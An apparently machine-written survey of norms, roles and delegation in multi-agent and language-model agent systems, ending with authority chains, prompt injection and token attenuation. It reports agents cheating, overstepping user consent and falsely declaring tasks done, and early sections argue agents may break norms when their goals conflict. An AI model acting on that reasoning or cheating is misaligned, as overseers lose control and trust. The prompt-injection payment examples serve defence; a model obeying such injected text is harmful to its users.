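Conte and Castelfranchi wanted agents that treat a norm as a reason to act rather than as a fixed part of their program. With Frank Dignum, they described how such an agent would work in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1999). Suppose a colleague tells Marta's booking agent that employees may not take flights before seven. The agent goes through three steps:

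1. **Recognise the norm.** It checks whether the colleague is entitled to make rules about travel, whether this one applies to Marta, and whether it serves the company or only the colleague, who may want the last seat on the 06:30. If the answers are satisfactory, the agent believes that there is a norm.
2. **Decide whether to accept it.** The agent makes the norm one of its own goals only if it sees this as serving a goal it already has, such as avoiding a penalty or keeping the company's trust.
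3. **Decide whether to obey.** The new goal competes with the agent's other goals. If the 06:30 is the only flight that gets Marta to her talk, the agent may accept the norm and still break it.

The first two steps apply Castelfranchi's double filter against influence to rules. They also let an agent adopt new norms when it joins a group its designer didn't know about, which an agent with built-in restrictions can't do. The third step matters most when norms conflict, because an agent that can't break any norm can't resolve the conflict.

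d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, in *Communicating Open Systems*, list three arguments that other researchers have given for norms that agents can violate. Human law works this way, breaking a norm sometimes serves the common goal better than keeping it, and autonomy is pointless in an agent that can't choose to disobey. The last argument goes too far. A robot on one-way roads can't choose to drive against the traffic, but it still plans its own route. The second argument is stronger because it depends only on the fact that people who write rules can't foresee every case.

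If agents can break norms, someone has to decide how to respond. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "disobedience" only for intentional violations and distinguishes four types.

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Penalty |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | No penalty |
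| Civil disobedience | Activists post breast-examination videos on a platform that bans nudity, in order to change the ban | Penalty, but the institution records the case as a reason to review the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich | Penalty, and the case doesn't count towards a review |

Slavkovik and colleagues warn that the ease of blocking actions in software makes it tempting to replace norms with hard constraints. An institution that does this can no longer see who would have broken the rule and why, which could have shown that the rule was bad.

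The scheme is an untested design that relies heavily on the reasons agents give. The speeding taxi has a motive to invent a medical emergency, and a language model can write a convincing excuse for almost anything. An institution would therefore need its own evidence, such as a record of where the passenger got out. Unintentional violations need a different remedy, since an agent that never recognised the norm mainly needs to be told about it.

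### Roles and organisations

Many rules apply to whoever holds a position rather than to a particular agent. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) presents MOISE+, a way of describing such positions in three parts, with a football team as the example.

The structure lists the roles and groups, how many agents each role needs, and the links between roles. An acquaintance link lets the holder of one role keep information about the holder of another, a communication link lets them talk, and an authority link lets one control the other. An authority link includes a communication link, which includes an acquaintance link. The coach has authority over players, and therefore over attackers, because an attacker is a kind of player. An agent may hold two roles at once only if the designer has declared them compatible.

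The functional part describes how the team reaches its shared goals. To score, the team gets the ball to midfield, then to the attack, and then kicks it at the opponent's goal. Each plan can include an estimate of how often it works, which the system updates with experience. Missions group the goals in a plan, and an agent that accepts a mission commits to every goal in it.

The third part connects the other two by stating which roles may or must take on which missions, and when. ("Deontic", in the title, means concerning obligations and permissions.) In the example, the goalkeeper is permitted to start the scoring plan, and once it does, the backs, midfielders and attackers must take on their missions. The plan requires the ball to reach midfield first, so a midfielder tries to get the ball only after that.

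Hübner and colleagues keep a team's structure separate from its plans because roles can still guide the team when no rehearsed plan fits the situation, while plans save it from having to work out every attack from scratch.

Roles also change who depends on whom. The goalkeeper may be no more skilled than the other players, but permission to start a plan gives the goalkeeper social power over them. Caire, van der Torre and Villata, in *Combining Norms, Roles, Dependence and Argumentation in Agreement Technologies*, show that a rule can have the same effect. If a motorway reserves a lane for cars with two or more people, a driver who could travel alone now depends on a passenger to use that lane. Sichman's original mechanism detects dependence from missing skills and resources, so it would not find this dependence, because the driver lacks neither.

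In MOISE+, agents decide for themselves whether to take on roles. The organisation doesn't create the agents, and they can have private goals that aren't in its description. The 2002 model specifies what a midfielder must do, but not what happens if the midfielder refuses. Later software for MOISE+ handles such refusals through both regimentation and enforcement (Hübner, 2009, *Organisational Programming*).

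### Institutions that control every message

An electronic institution puts software between the agents. d'Inverno and colleagues base their example on a Spanish fish market, where buyers register, bid in an auction and then pay. Each activity is a "scene" with its own roles and a list of the messages each role may send at each point. The institution also controls how agents move between scenes, so a buyer can't enter the auction without registering first.

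Agents in the institution never contact each other directly. Each agent has a "governor", a program that belongs to the institution and carries the agent's messages. If John bids for a box of fish, his governor and the program in charge of the scene check the bid against the rules and what has happened so far. In a rising auction, for example, a bid must be higher than the last. A message that breaks the rules has no effect on the market. If John wins, the institution subtracts the price from his credit.

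The institution works without information about what John wants or how he decides, so it suits agents from many designers. Omicini and Ricci, in *Coordination and Trust in MAS*, describe it as the place where agents and designers implicitly put their trust. A seller who has never met John can deal with him because the market checks his credit. But the market can check only what passes through its software, so its governors would not detect two buyers agreeing by telephone not to bid against each other.

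d'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that their model isn't built to change a protocol or add a scene while the market is running. If the buyers find a better way to run the auction, they can't simply start using it.

### When an action counts as something more

In an auction, raising a hand can count as a bid. The philosopher John Searle described the rules behind this as having the form "X counts as Y in context C". In 1996, Jones and Sergot gave a logical account of such rules to explain institutional power. An agent has this power when its action, performed in the right role and circumstances, creates a new fact within an institution. For example, an auctioneer can sell a box of fish by announcing that it is sold, but a visitor cannot sell it by saying the same words.

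Institutional power differs from both ability and permission. The visitor can say the words but has no power to sell. An agent can also have power without permission. Suppose a company tells an airline that its booking agent may buy tickets in the company's name, but privately tells the agent to stay under €200. If the agent orders a €450 ticket, the order may well count as a purchase by the company, which then has to pay. The company can complain to whoever runs the agent, but the airline has done nothing wrong.

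In dependence theory, an agent has power over another agent that needs something from it. Institutional power comes from a rule, but it often creates dependence too. Any buyer at an auction could say "sold", but buyers depend on the auctioneer because the sale is complete only when the auctioneer says it.

### One spending limit, four devices

Suppose ten employees are going to the conference in Lisbon, each with a booking agent. The company has set aside €2,000 and limits each agent to €200. When Marta's agent comes to book, the only flight that will get her there in time costs €230.

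| Device | How the limit works | What the agent can do about the €230 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Social law | Every designer leaves purchases over €200 out of the agent's possible plans | Look for another way to travel |
| Norm with a penalty | The company tells the agents the limit and penalises overspending | Decide whether the trip is worth the penalty |
| Role | A "booker" may spend €200, and a "travel manager" may approve more | Ask the travel manager |
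| Electronic institution | Payment software keeps each agent's balance and stops any order above it | Place the order, which the software will stop |

The social law guarantees that each agent will have €200 available, whatever the other nine do. It is useful in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense as long as suitable flights cost no more than that. If they cost €230, the law is no longer useful, because Marta's agent cannot reach its goal and only the designers can change the law. The law also works only if all ten designers followed it, which the company may be unable to check.

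Under the norm, Marta's agent can get her to Lisbon, but the company loses its guarantee. If every agent pays €230, the money runs out after eight tickets and two employees stay at home. A penalty helps only if the agent, or the person behind it, cares about being penalised.

The role moves the decision to someone who can see the whole budget and may know that two of the ten have cancelled. This takes time, and the seat may sell out before the manager answers. It also fails if the same agent holds both roles and approves its own request. In MOISE+, an agent cannot hold both roles unless the designer has declared them compatible.

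The payment software sets the firmest limit because it works no matter who designed the agent or what the agent's goals are. It has to keep a running balance, as the fish market does, because if it checked only the size of each order, an agent could buy the journey in two parts at €115 each. The company could also use institutional power by agreeing with the airline that orders above €200 don't count as the company's. The agent could still send such an order, but no sale would follow.

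The norm lets the agent decide whether to exceed the limit, and the role lets it decide whether to ask. The other two devices allow neither choice, although the agent still has planning autonomy over everything below €200. This company would probably do best to combine the payment software with a travel manager who can raise an agent's balance. The software protects the other employees' money, and the manager can correct a limit that is too low.

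### Norms among language-model agents

A written instruction to a language model works as a norm rather than a social law, because the model can break it. To regiment the rule, a developer has to build it into the program that carries out the model's requests.

Stated norms still make a difference. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Code overstepped less often when it was told what the user had agreed to. Wei and colleagues gave their agents a policy on who may cancel a promise, which was in effect a rule about institutional power. Without it, larger models often obeyed a colleague who had no such power, a failure at the recognition step. Rejecting bad work also helps, but about a third of the agents in Vaid's experiments still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat rejected.

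Agents can also develop their own rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz had asked whether agents might settle on a social law by trial and error, without a designer. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested a similar idea in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and rewarded them if both chose the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations came to use the same name. Some populations favoured particular names even though individual agents did not. A committed minority that always used a different name could also get the rest to adopt it.

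An agent gains nothing by departing from these conventions once the others have settled on them. A spending limit is harder to maintain because each agent may do better by breaking it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of problem using a game in which contributions to a shared pot benefit everyone but cost the contributor. Agents could choose between a group that allowed members to pay to punish or reward one another and a group that did not. Some models kept cooperating at a high level, while others cooperated less over time. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, sustained less cooperation than several ordinary models. Those models are now old, so the ranking may not hold for current agents, but the result is a reason not to assume that more capable agents will make an institution work just because it lets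 them punish one another.

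## How do today's AI agents divide work, and where does it fail?

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a team of an orchestrator and sub-agents from 2025, a feature of the assistant Claude that answers questions by searching the web. A question goes through five steps:

1. The orchestrator makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory. It needs this copy because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the system cuts off anything beyond that.
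2. The orchestrator creates sub-agents and gives each one part of the question.
3. The sub-agents search at the same time, judge what they find and decide what to look for next. Each returns its findings to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator combines the findings. If something is missing, it changes its plan or creates more sub-agents.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the finished text to their sources, and the user receives the result.

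This is open delegation, since the orchestrator gives the sub-agent a question and leaves the search to it. But the orchestrator can't correct a sub-agent during a search, and the sub-agents can't communicate with one another, so the first instructions have to be good. Early versions of the orchestrator gave short ones, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the orchestrator tell each sub-agent what to find out, what form the answer should take, which tools and sources to use, and where its task ends.

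### Why copies of one model delegate to each other

Sichman's researchers needed each other because one could typeset and another could write. Language-model agents often don't differ in skill this way. An orchestrator and its sub-agents may be copies of the same model, and the orchestrator could do any one of the searches itself.

One reason to delegate anyway is to save room in the orchestrator's context window. A sub-agent can read dozens of web pages and return a few paragraphs. Delegation can also save time. According to Anthropic, running sub-agents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Sub-agents can also have different tools. An agent that can search only the web can't find information that exists only in a company's internal chat.

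The last reason is to get an independent check. An agent that did not write an answer may catch a mistake the writer missed. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends pairing a generator with a verifier when quality is critical and the criteria are explicit. But two copies of a model are less independent than two people, because they may well make the same mistake.

An orchestrator usually depends on its sub-agents only weakly, because it could do the work alone, but more slowly. It depends on them strongly when the material doesn't fit into one context window.

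On its own test of research tasks, Anthropic found that a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 working alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the work and found the names, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

But teams also use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, so it is unclear how much of the 90.2% came from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens.

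### Do teams do better on the same budget?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams of agents with single agents given the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. It covers nine models and six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The table compares a single agent with a team led by an orchestrator.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Team | Relative change |
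|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

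Kim and colleagues also tested teams of peers that debate, teams that combine an orchestrator with some debate, and teams of isolated agents. Across all four designs, the average change was −0.3%. The isolated agents did worst overall, and on PlanCraft they succeeded only 17% of the time. This was partly because the study's system joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.

The large gain and the large loss both depend on whether the work splits into independent parts. For a financial question, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and makes the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took only one step and every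 agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but it isn't a firm rule. Debating peers raised the score on WorkBench from 62.9% to 66.4%, and the orchestrator's team did worse on Terminal-Bench than the single agent, which scored only 34.4%.

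The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper calls the threshold its most robust finding because one result holds after a correction for having only six benchmarks. But that result shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. The result relevant to the threshold is that extra agents help less on easier tasks, and it does not hold after the correction. It seems safer to decide whether to add agents based on whether the parts of a task can be done separately.

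These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. Kim and colleagues held the total budget fixed, so each member of a team had less to work with. Under that condition, dividing the work helps only on some tasks. A team can still use more tokens on a job than one agent's context window allows, which can be worth the money when the job is valuable. The table averages over models ranging from weaker ones, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to stronger ones, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so small differences in the table mean little.

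Larger teams spend more of their effort on communication. In the same tests, a single agent needed 7.2 turns of reasoning on average, and a team with an orchestrator needed 27.7. When Kim and colleagues varied team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar number for teams that build web applications, where each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. The team's total still rose with every agent added, so this doesn't show that eight agents get more done per token than four.

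A team's performance also depends on which of its agents are more capable. On the web-browsing benchmark, teams with strong sub-agents and a weaker orchestrator outperformed teams with the reverse arrangement, for all three developers' models. Anthropic's own system uses the stronger model as the orchestrator, as most people probably would.

### When is a task worth delegating?

An agent that hands over a task has to explain it and check the result, and it may have to negotiate first. Tomašev and colleagues call this extra work the delegation overhead, and propose a "complexity floor" below which an agent should do the task itself. Tasks below the floor are short, predictable and not very important.

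A copy of an agent is no better at a task than the agent itself, so the benefit of delegating to one has to come from saving time, saving room in the agent's context or checking its work. Suppose Marta's agent needs to know whether a fare includes a suitcase, and reading the airline's page takes 3,000 tokens (the numbers here are invented). If the agent asks a copy of itself, the copy still has to read the page, and the two need perhaps 1,500 more tokens to write the request, read it and check the answer. If the agent has to compare the rules of 40 airlines, delegating still adds overhead, but 40 copies can read at once, and the agent receives 40 short answers instead of 120,000 tokens of web pages.

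Agents are bad at judging how many sub-agents a task needs. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. Anthropic therefore added rules to the instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven features that should govern how an agent delegates tasks above the floor. The table shows those with the clearest consequences.

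| Feature | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Verifiability: how easily someone can check the result | If a program can check it, the delegator needs little trust. Otherwise it needs a trusted agent or costly supervision. |
| Reversibility: whether someone can undo the effects | Sending an e-mail or making a trade needs stricter control than writing a draft. |
| Contextuality: how much background the task needs | A task that needs a lot of private information should not go to an agent with little trust. |
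| Subjectivity: how far success is a matter of taste | A logo needs rounds of feedback from a person. |

Their main safety rule is that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If not, it should split the task until each part can be checked. For example, it could split "organise my trip", which is hard to check, into easily checked parts such as "buy a ticket for under €200 on a flight that lands before ten".

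This is sensible for travel, but splitting a task doesn't always make it checkable. A program could check the length and spelling of every paragraph in Marta's talk, but those checks wouldn't show whether the talk is interesting. Parts can also pass their checks and fail to fit together, like the flight on Sunday and the hotel room from Monday. Each further split also adds a handover, and handovers did a lot of damage on PlanCraft.

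### Finding a delegatee and replacing it

Tomašev and colleagues propose matching tasks with agents through markets in which delegators advertise tasks and agents or people bid for them, as in the Contract Net. Language models let the two sides discuss the details in ordinary language before committing. A contract then protects both, for example by compensating the delegatee if the delegator cancels.

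To choose well among bids, a delegator needs reliable information about the bidders. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) cites work by Prakash (2026) in which choosing delegatees by quality failed badly when the delegator couldn't verify their claims about themselves. Tomašev and colleagues propose relying instead on reputation, a public record of what an agent has done. Because an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks, they propose a separate credential for each skill.

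Even when agents are honest, the delegator may not know what each one can do. *MonoScale* (2026) describes a system of ten agents, one of which could read images. A question depended on a picture in a scientific paper, but the orchestrator sent it to an agent that searched text. In a second version, the orchestrator had practised on other tasks and stored what it learned about each agent, and it chose the agent that could read images. The method's developers picked this example to illustrate their point, but it still shows that an orchestrator can objectively depend on an agent that it has no reason to call.

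Tomašev and colleagues want the delegator to monitor work once it has started. The delegator can check only the final result, which takes little effort, or follow the steps, which suits long or critical tasks better. It can ask for reports or watch for changes in a shared file. If the delegatee is too slow, exceeds its budget, fails a check or stops answering, the delegator looks for the cause and decides what to do. It may automatically give the task to another agent if the failure's effects are reversible. If they are irreversible and the task is critical, it must stop the work or call a person.

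Replacing delegatees too readily also causes problems. Two barely qualified agents might pass a task back and forth, or one failure might set off a series of reassignments. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods before an agent can bid again, and fees that rise with each reassignment.

The framework is a proposal, which Tomašev and colleagues support with research on human organisations rather than experiments. Later studies bear on some of its assumptions, such as the burden of overhead and the danger of unverified claims, but apparently nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

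### Setting the degree of delegation during the job

The framework lists what a delegator should consider but gives no formula for deciding. Sun offers one. In Safe Bilevel Delegation, an orchestrator chooses a sub-agent and also a degree of delegation α between 0 and 1, which it can change at every step. At 0 the sub-agent only makes a recommendation. At 1 it acts without review. In between, the system blends the sub-agent's choice with a default. If a sub-agent wants to put 80% of a portfolio into one share, the default is 20%, and α is 0.25, then the system invests

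0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%.

To choose α, the method weighs safety against efficiency. A neural network looks at the situation s and sets a weight λ(s), also between 0 and 1. The orchestrator then looks for the way of delegating that minimises

λ(s) × (rate of unsafe decisions) + (1 − λ(s)) × (cost of work done badly or not at all),

while keeping the probability of a safe decision above a fixed level, such as 95%. In a hospital, for instance, the network should raise λ when a patient's condition worsens. This should lower α and give more of the decision back to the orchestrator or a doctor. Sun proves that, under the assumptions of the model, a higher λ never makes the decisions less safe.

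The method resembles Falcone and Castelfranchi's adjustable autonomy, but replaces the delegator's judgement about each part of a task with a single number. A single number works better for a portfolio than for a plane ticket, because Marta's agent can't buy part of a seat. Someone also has to specify beforehand which decisions count as safe, which is often the hardest part.

The way the network learns λ seems to have a more basic problem. It learns by minimising the same weighted sum, so if a safe option is always available, such as never letting a sub-agent act alone, it can always get a perfect score by setting λ to 1 everywhere. Unfinished work then has a weight of zero, and nothing in the sum rewards the network for letting anyone do the job. The first version of the paper plans experiments but reports none, so it is not known how much this would matter in practice.

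### Three groups of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined complete records of runs by seven multi-agent systems and listed 14 ways in which the systems fail. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored only 0.24 on the first five runs, so they rewrote the definitions until they reached 0.88. The list, known as MAST, is now based on more than 1,600 runs. Just over two fifths of the failures involved specification and system design, roughly a third involved coordination, and the rest involved checking.

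Failures of specification include ignoring instructions, repeating steps, losing earlier parts of the conversation and failing to stop at the right point. The vague request about semiconductors is another example. Agents also fail for much more mundane reasons, such as writing output in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025) found that this caused between 22% and 57% of failures, depending on the questions, in one system running on a small model.

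Coordination fails when an agent withholds information, ignores what another has told it, or guesses instead of asking. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports a finer classification of handoff failures between agents: the message may lack something the receiver needs, a reference may change meaning along the way, the content may get garbled, or the receiver may be unable to do the task.

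More communication among agents doesn't always help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised one another's estimates and the group abandoned a correct minority view. In Kim and colleagues' tests, misunderstandings and conflicts over who does what made up 1.8% of errors in teams with only an orchestrator, but 12.4% in teams whose members also talked among themselves.

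Checking fails when agents stop too early, skip the check or do it badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes another case, in which agents worked one after another and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. An orchestrator that compares its sub-agents' work can prevent some of these failures. Kim and colleagues put the rate of errors from overlooking earlier information at 8.3% for teams with such an orchestrator, against 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

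Kim and colleagues report that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that errors cause during a run. Teams fail at the task itself only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

It is also hard to tell which flaws cause a run to fail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so its classification can't show whether the same flaws are as common in successful runs.

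### Which failures have better models removed?

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the MAST list to 310 runs across three models of different strength and compared the successful runs with the failed ones. In each run, an agent had to find the cause of a fault in a large computer system.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi-K2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
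|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the causes found | 12.4% | 28.6% | 75.5% |
| Kinds of failure in each failed run | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Runs in which the agent lost earlier parts of the conversation | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Runs in which its actions did not match its reasoning | 94% | 92% (failed runs only) | 31% |

The strongest model no longer lost track of the conversation, and it was much less likely to describe one step and then take another. Format errors like those in *MASLab* have probably become rare in strong models, since the *MASLab* errors came from a model with only 14 billion parameters. Some supposed failures turned out to be harmless. For example, Kimi-K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its *successful* runs, often with good reason, just as an engineer rechecks a reading to see whether a repair has worked.

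Poor checking was still a problem. Gemini 3 Flash often found the right signals but then declared the problem solved without confirming that it was. Incorrect checks were 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones.

The data provide less evidence about coordination, because Sebin and colleagues studied an agent working with tools rather than a team. Their study also shows that many failures on the MAST list have little to do with dividing work. A better model may write clearer instructions and ask better questions. But however capable a sub-agent is, it can't use information it hasn't been given, and the two sub-agents that both studied supply chains had no way to find out about each other.

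Cemri and colleagues suspected that better models would not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. The comparison supports them on problems with checking but not on problems with memory, which a better model fixed without other changes. The comparison covers only one kind of task, and developers have since released stronger models than Gemini 3 Flash.

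Changes to the system seem to help more than changes to the instructions. According to Sebin and colleagues, manual fixes such as better prompts improved performance by at most about 15.6%, while structural changes improved it by up to 53%. Structural changes include adding an agent that reminds the others what has happened, or a fixed procedure for when to stop. For strong models, the researchers recommend that developers never leave it to an agent to decide that it has finished, and that the system first require outside evidence, such as an alarm that has switched itself off.

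## Who holds authority, and who answers for the result, in a chain of agents?

When Marta's assistant hands her flight booking to a second agent, it must also give that agent permission to spend her money. Both agents then hold some of Marta's authority, and either could misuse it. If the booking goes wrong, she will want to know who should answer for it.

### The confused deputy

An agent can misuse authority without meaning to. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a case involving a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept statistics, and the folder also held customers' billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did,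 and it used that permission to carry out the user's request. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem.

Prompt injection makes language-model agents easy to confuse in this way. Suppose the assistant can read Marta's e-mail and pay with her card, and a message contains hidden instructions to pay an invoice. If the model obeys, the bank receives a valid payment order from an agent entitled to send one.

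Developers usually limit an agent by choosing which tools it gets. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that this isn't enough. The list of tools determines whether an agent can issue refunds, but not whether it may send a particular refund of a particular amount to a particular account. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three agent toolkits (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that, by default, none of them checks the values in each request against a policy before carrying it out. Developers can add such a check, and Stripe's servers may make checks that the public code doesn't show.

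In one demonstration, LangChain carried out a request in a scripted model output to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account in a mock payment system. The same request failed after Mellafe Zuvic added a check against a list of approved accounts.

Some models make such requests more often than others. In related tests, an attacker's text presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models. These were attempts in a sandbox, so they don't show how often real attacks succeed. The gap matters for chains because a team may pair a strong orchestrator with cheaper sub-agents, as Anthropic's research system does.

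### Following one grant down the chain

The usual remedy is attenuation, under which each agent passes on only the permissions that the next one needs. If the first agent's permissions are the set P₁ and the second agent's are P₂, then

P₂ ⊆ P₁.

In an invented example, Marta asks her assistant to arrange a trip to Lisbon, and the assistant delegates the flight booking to another agent. An authorisation server, a program that the others trust to issue permissions, gives each agent a token, which is a signed piece of data that the agent presents with every request.

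| What the token records | Assistant's token | Flight agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Marta | Marta, through the assistant |
| Holder | The assistant | The flight agent |
| Scope | Read Monday's calendar; spend up to €400 on travel to Lisbon | Buy one flight to Lisbon for up to €200 |
| Expiry | Six o'clock this evening | Ten minutes from now |

The grant goes through four steps:

1. Marta logs in and approves the assistant's permissions, and the server issues the first token.
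2. The assistant asks for a token for the flight agent. The server checks that the assistant really holds the first token and that the new scope fits inside the old one.
3. The flight agent sends its order with the second token. A program in front of the booking system checks the signature, holder, scope and expiry, and refuses the order if any of them is wrong.
4. If Marta changes her mind, she revokes the first token, and the server also cancels every token that came from it.

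No language model takes part in the check in step 3, so a prompt injection can't bypass it. If the flight agent follows a hidden instruction, the most it can do is buy a bad flight to Lisbon for up to €200. It can't read Marta's calendar or book a hotel. Attenuation limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the flight agent can still misuse the one right it has.

Revoking a token can't undo a purchase, and it works only if the program that checks the tokens is notified in time. If it isn't, the token remains valid until its ten-minute expiry. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a system should also revoke tokens automatically, all the way down the chain, when an agent behaves suspiciously or its reputation suddenly drops.

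Another weakness is that the assistant's model sets how much of its authority to hand over, so a hijacked assistant could give the flight agent all the authority it holds, but no more. Mellafe Zuvic argues that a person or system outside the model's influence must set the limits, since the same injection that corrupts a request could also corrupt a limit set by the model. In the example, only the limits Marta approved meet this standard. Tomašev and colleagues suggest also restricting which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that can book flights well may still be bad at judging other agents.

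Narrow permissions also reduce the freedom that open delegation gives an agent. If the only suitable seat costs €230, more than its token allows, the flight agent has to ask for a new one. A delegator who issues a tighter token therefore has to know more about the task in advance.

### What the existing standards cover

OAuth is the common standard for letting one program use a person's account with another without the password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones and colleagues, 2020) ext

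ends it so that a program can trade one token for another, for either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the new holder is indistinguishable from the original user, so an airline would see only Marta. In delegation, the token names both Marta and the agent acting for her, and can also list earlier agents in the chain.

Token exchange allows the new token to have a narrower scope than the original but doesn't require it. It also creates no lasting link between the two, so cancelling the original token does not by itself cancel the new one. The authorisation server in the example does more than the standard requires on both points.

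Capability tokens make attenuation a property of the token itself. In one kind, the macaroon, any holder can add a restriction without contacting the server. The server starts with a secret key k and computes a first signature from the token's identifier. Each new restriction cᵢ then produces a new signature from the old one:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier), sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The assistant adds "flights only, up to €200", computes the new signature and passes on only that one. The flight agent can add further restrictions, but it can't remove this one because it can't recover the earlier signature. The server has k, so it can recompute the whole series and check the last signature. Tomašev and colleagues propose building such tokens for AI agents, for example one that gives an agent read-only access to a single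 project folder.

A plain macaroon works for whoever has it, including a thief, unless one of the restrictions names the holder. The server also gets no record that the assistant passed the token on unless the agents make one.

The Model Context Protocol covers a different link, between an agent and the servers that provide its tools. Under its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must reject any token not issued for it and must not pass the tokens it receives on to other services. To use another service, it must get a separate token. Without this rule, a badly run weather server could use the token it got from Marta's assistant elsewhere in her name. A server between agents and an outside service must also get the user's consent for each newly registered program, so that an attacker's program cannot rely on consent Marta gave to a different one. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*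 (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July 2026 revision as turning lessons from confused-deputy failures into fixed requirements.

These requirements bind only developers who use them, because the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Its rules cover connections over the web but not programs that run on the same machine.

| | Shows who acts for whom | Makes permissions shrink | Limits where a token works | Cancels later tokens too |
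|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Yes, if the server issues a delegation token | Possible, not required | On request | Not by default |
| Capability tokens | Traces back to the first grant | Yes | If a restriction does so | Depends on the system |
| MCP rules | Not between agents | No | Yes, to one server | Not between agents |

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards have no consistent way to show that an agent is acting for someone else, and proposes one. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose rules for preserving and checking the list of agents across several token exchanges. Both documents are drafts of a kind that any engineer may submit, and neither is a standard.

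### How much protection do agent frameworks provide?

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker fully controls what the model produces, and ask whether the rest of the system still keeps the agent within its permissions. They list eight requirements. Authority must be traceable to a person, shrink at each step, work only for its holder and expire soon. Keys must change regularly, revocation must reach everyone who checks tokens, a log must show who did what, and a program other than the model must enforce the limits.

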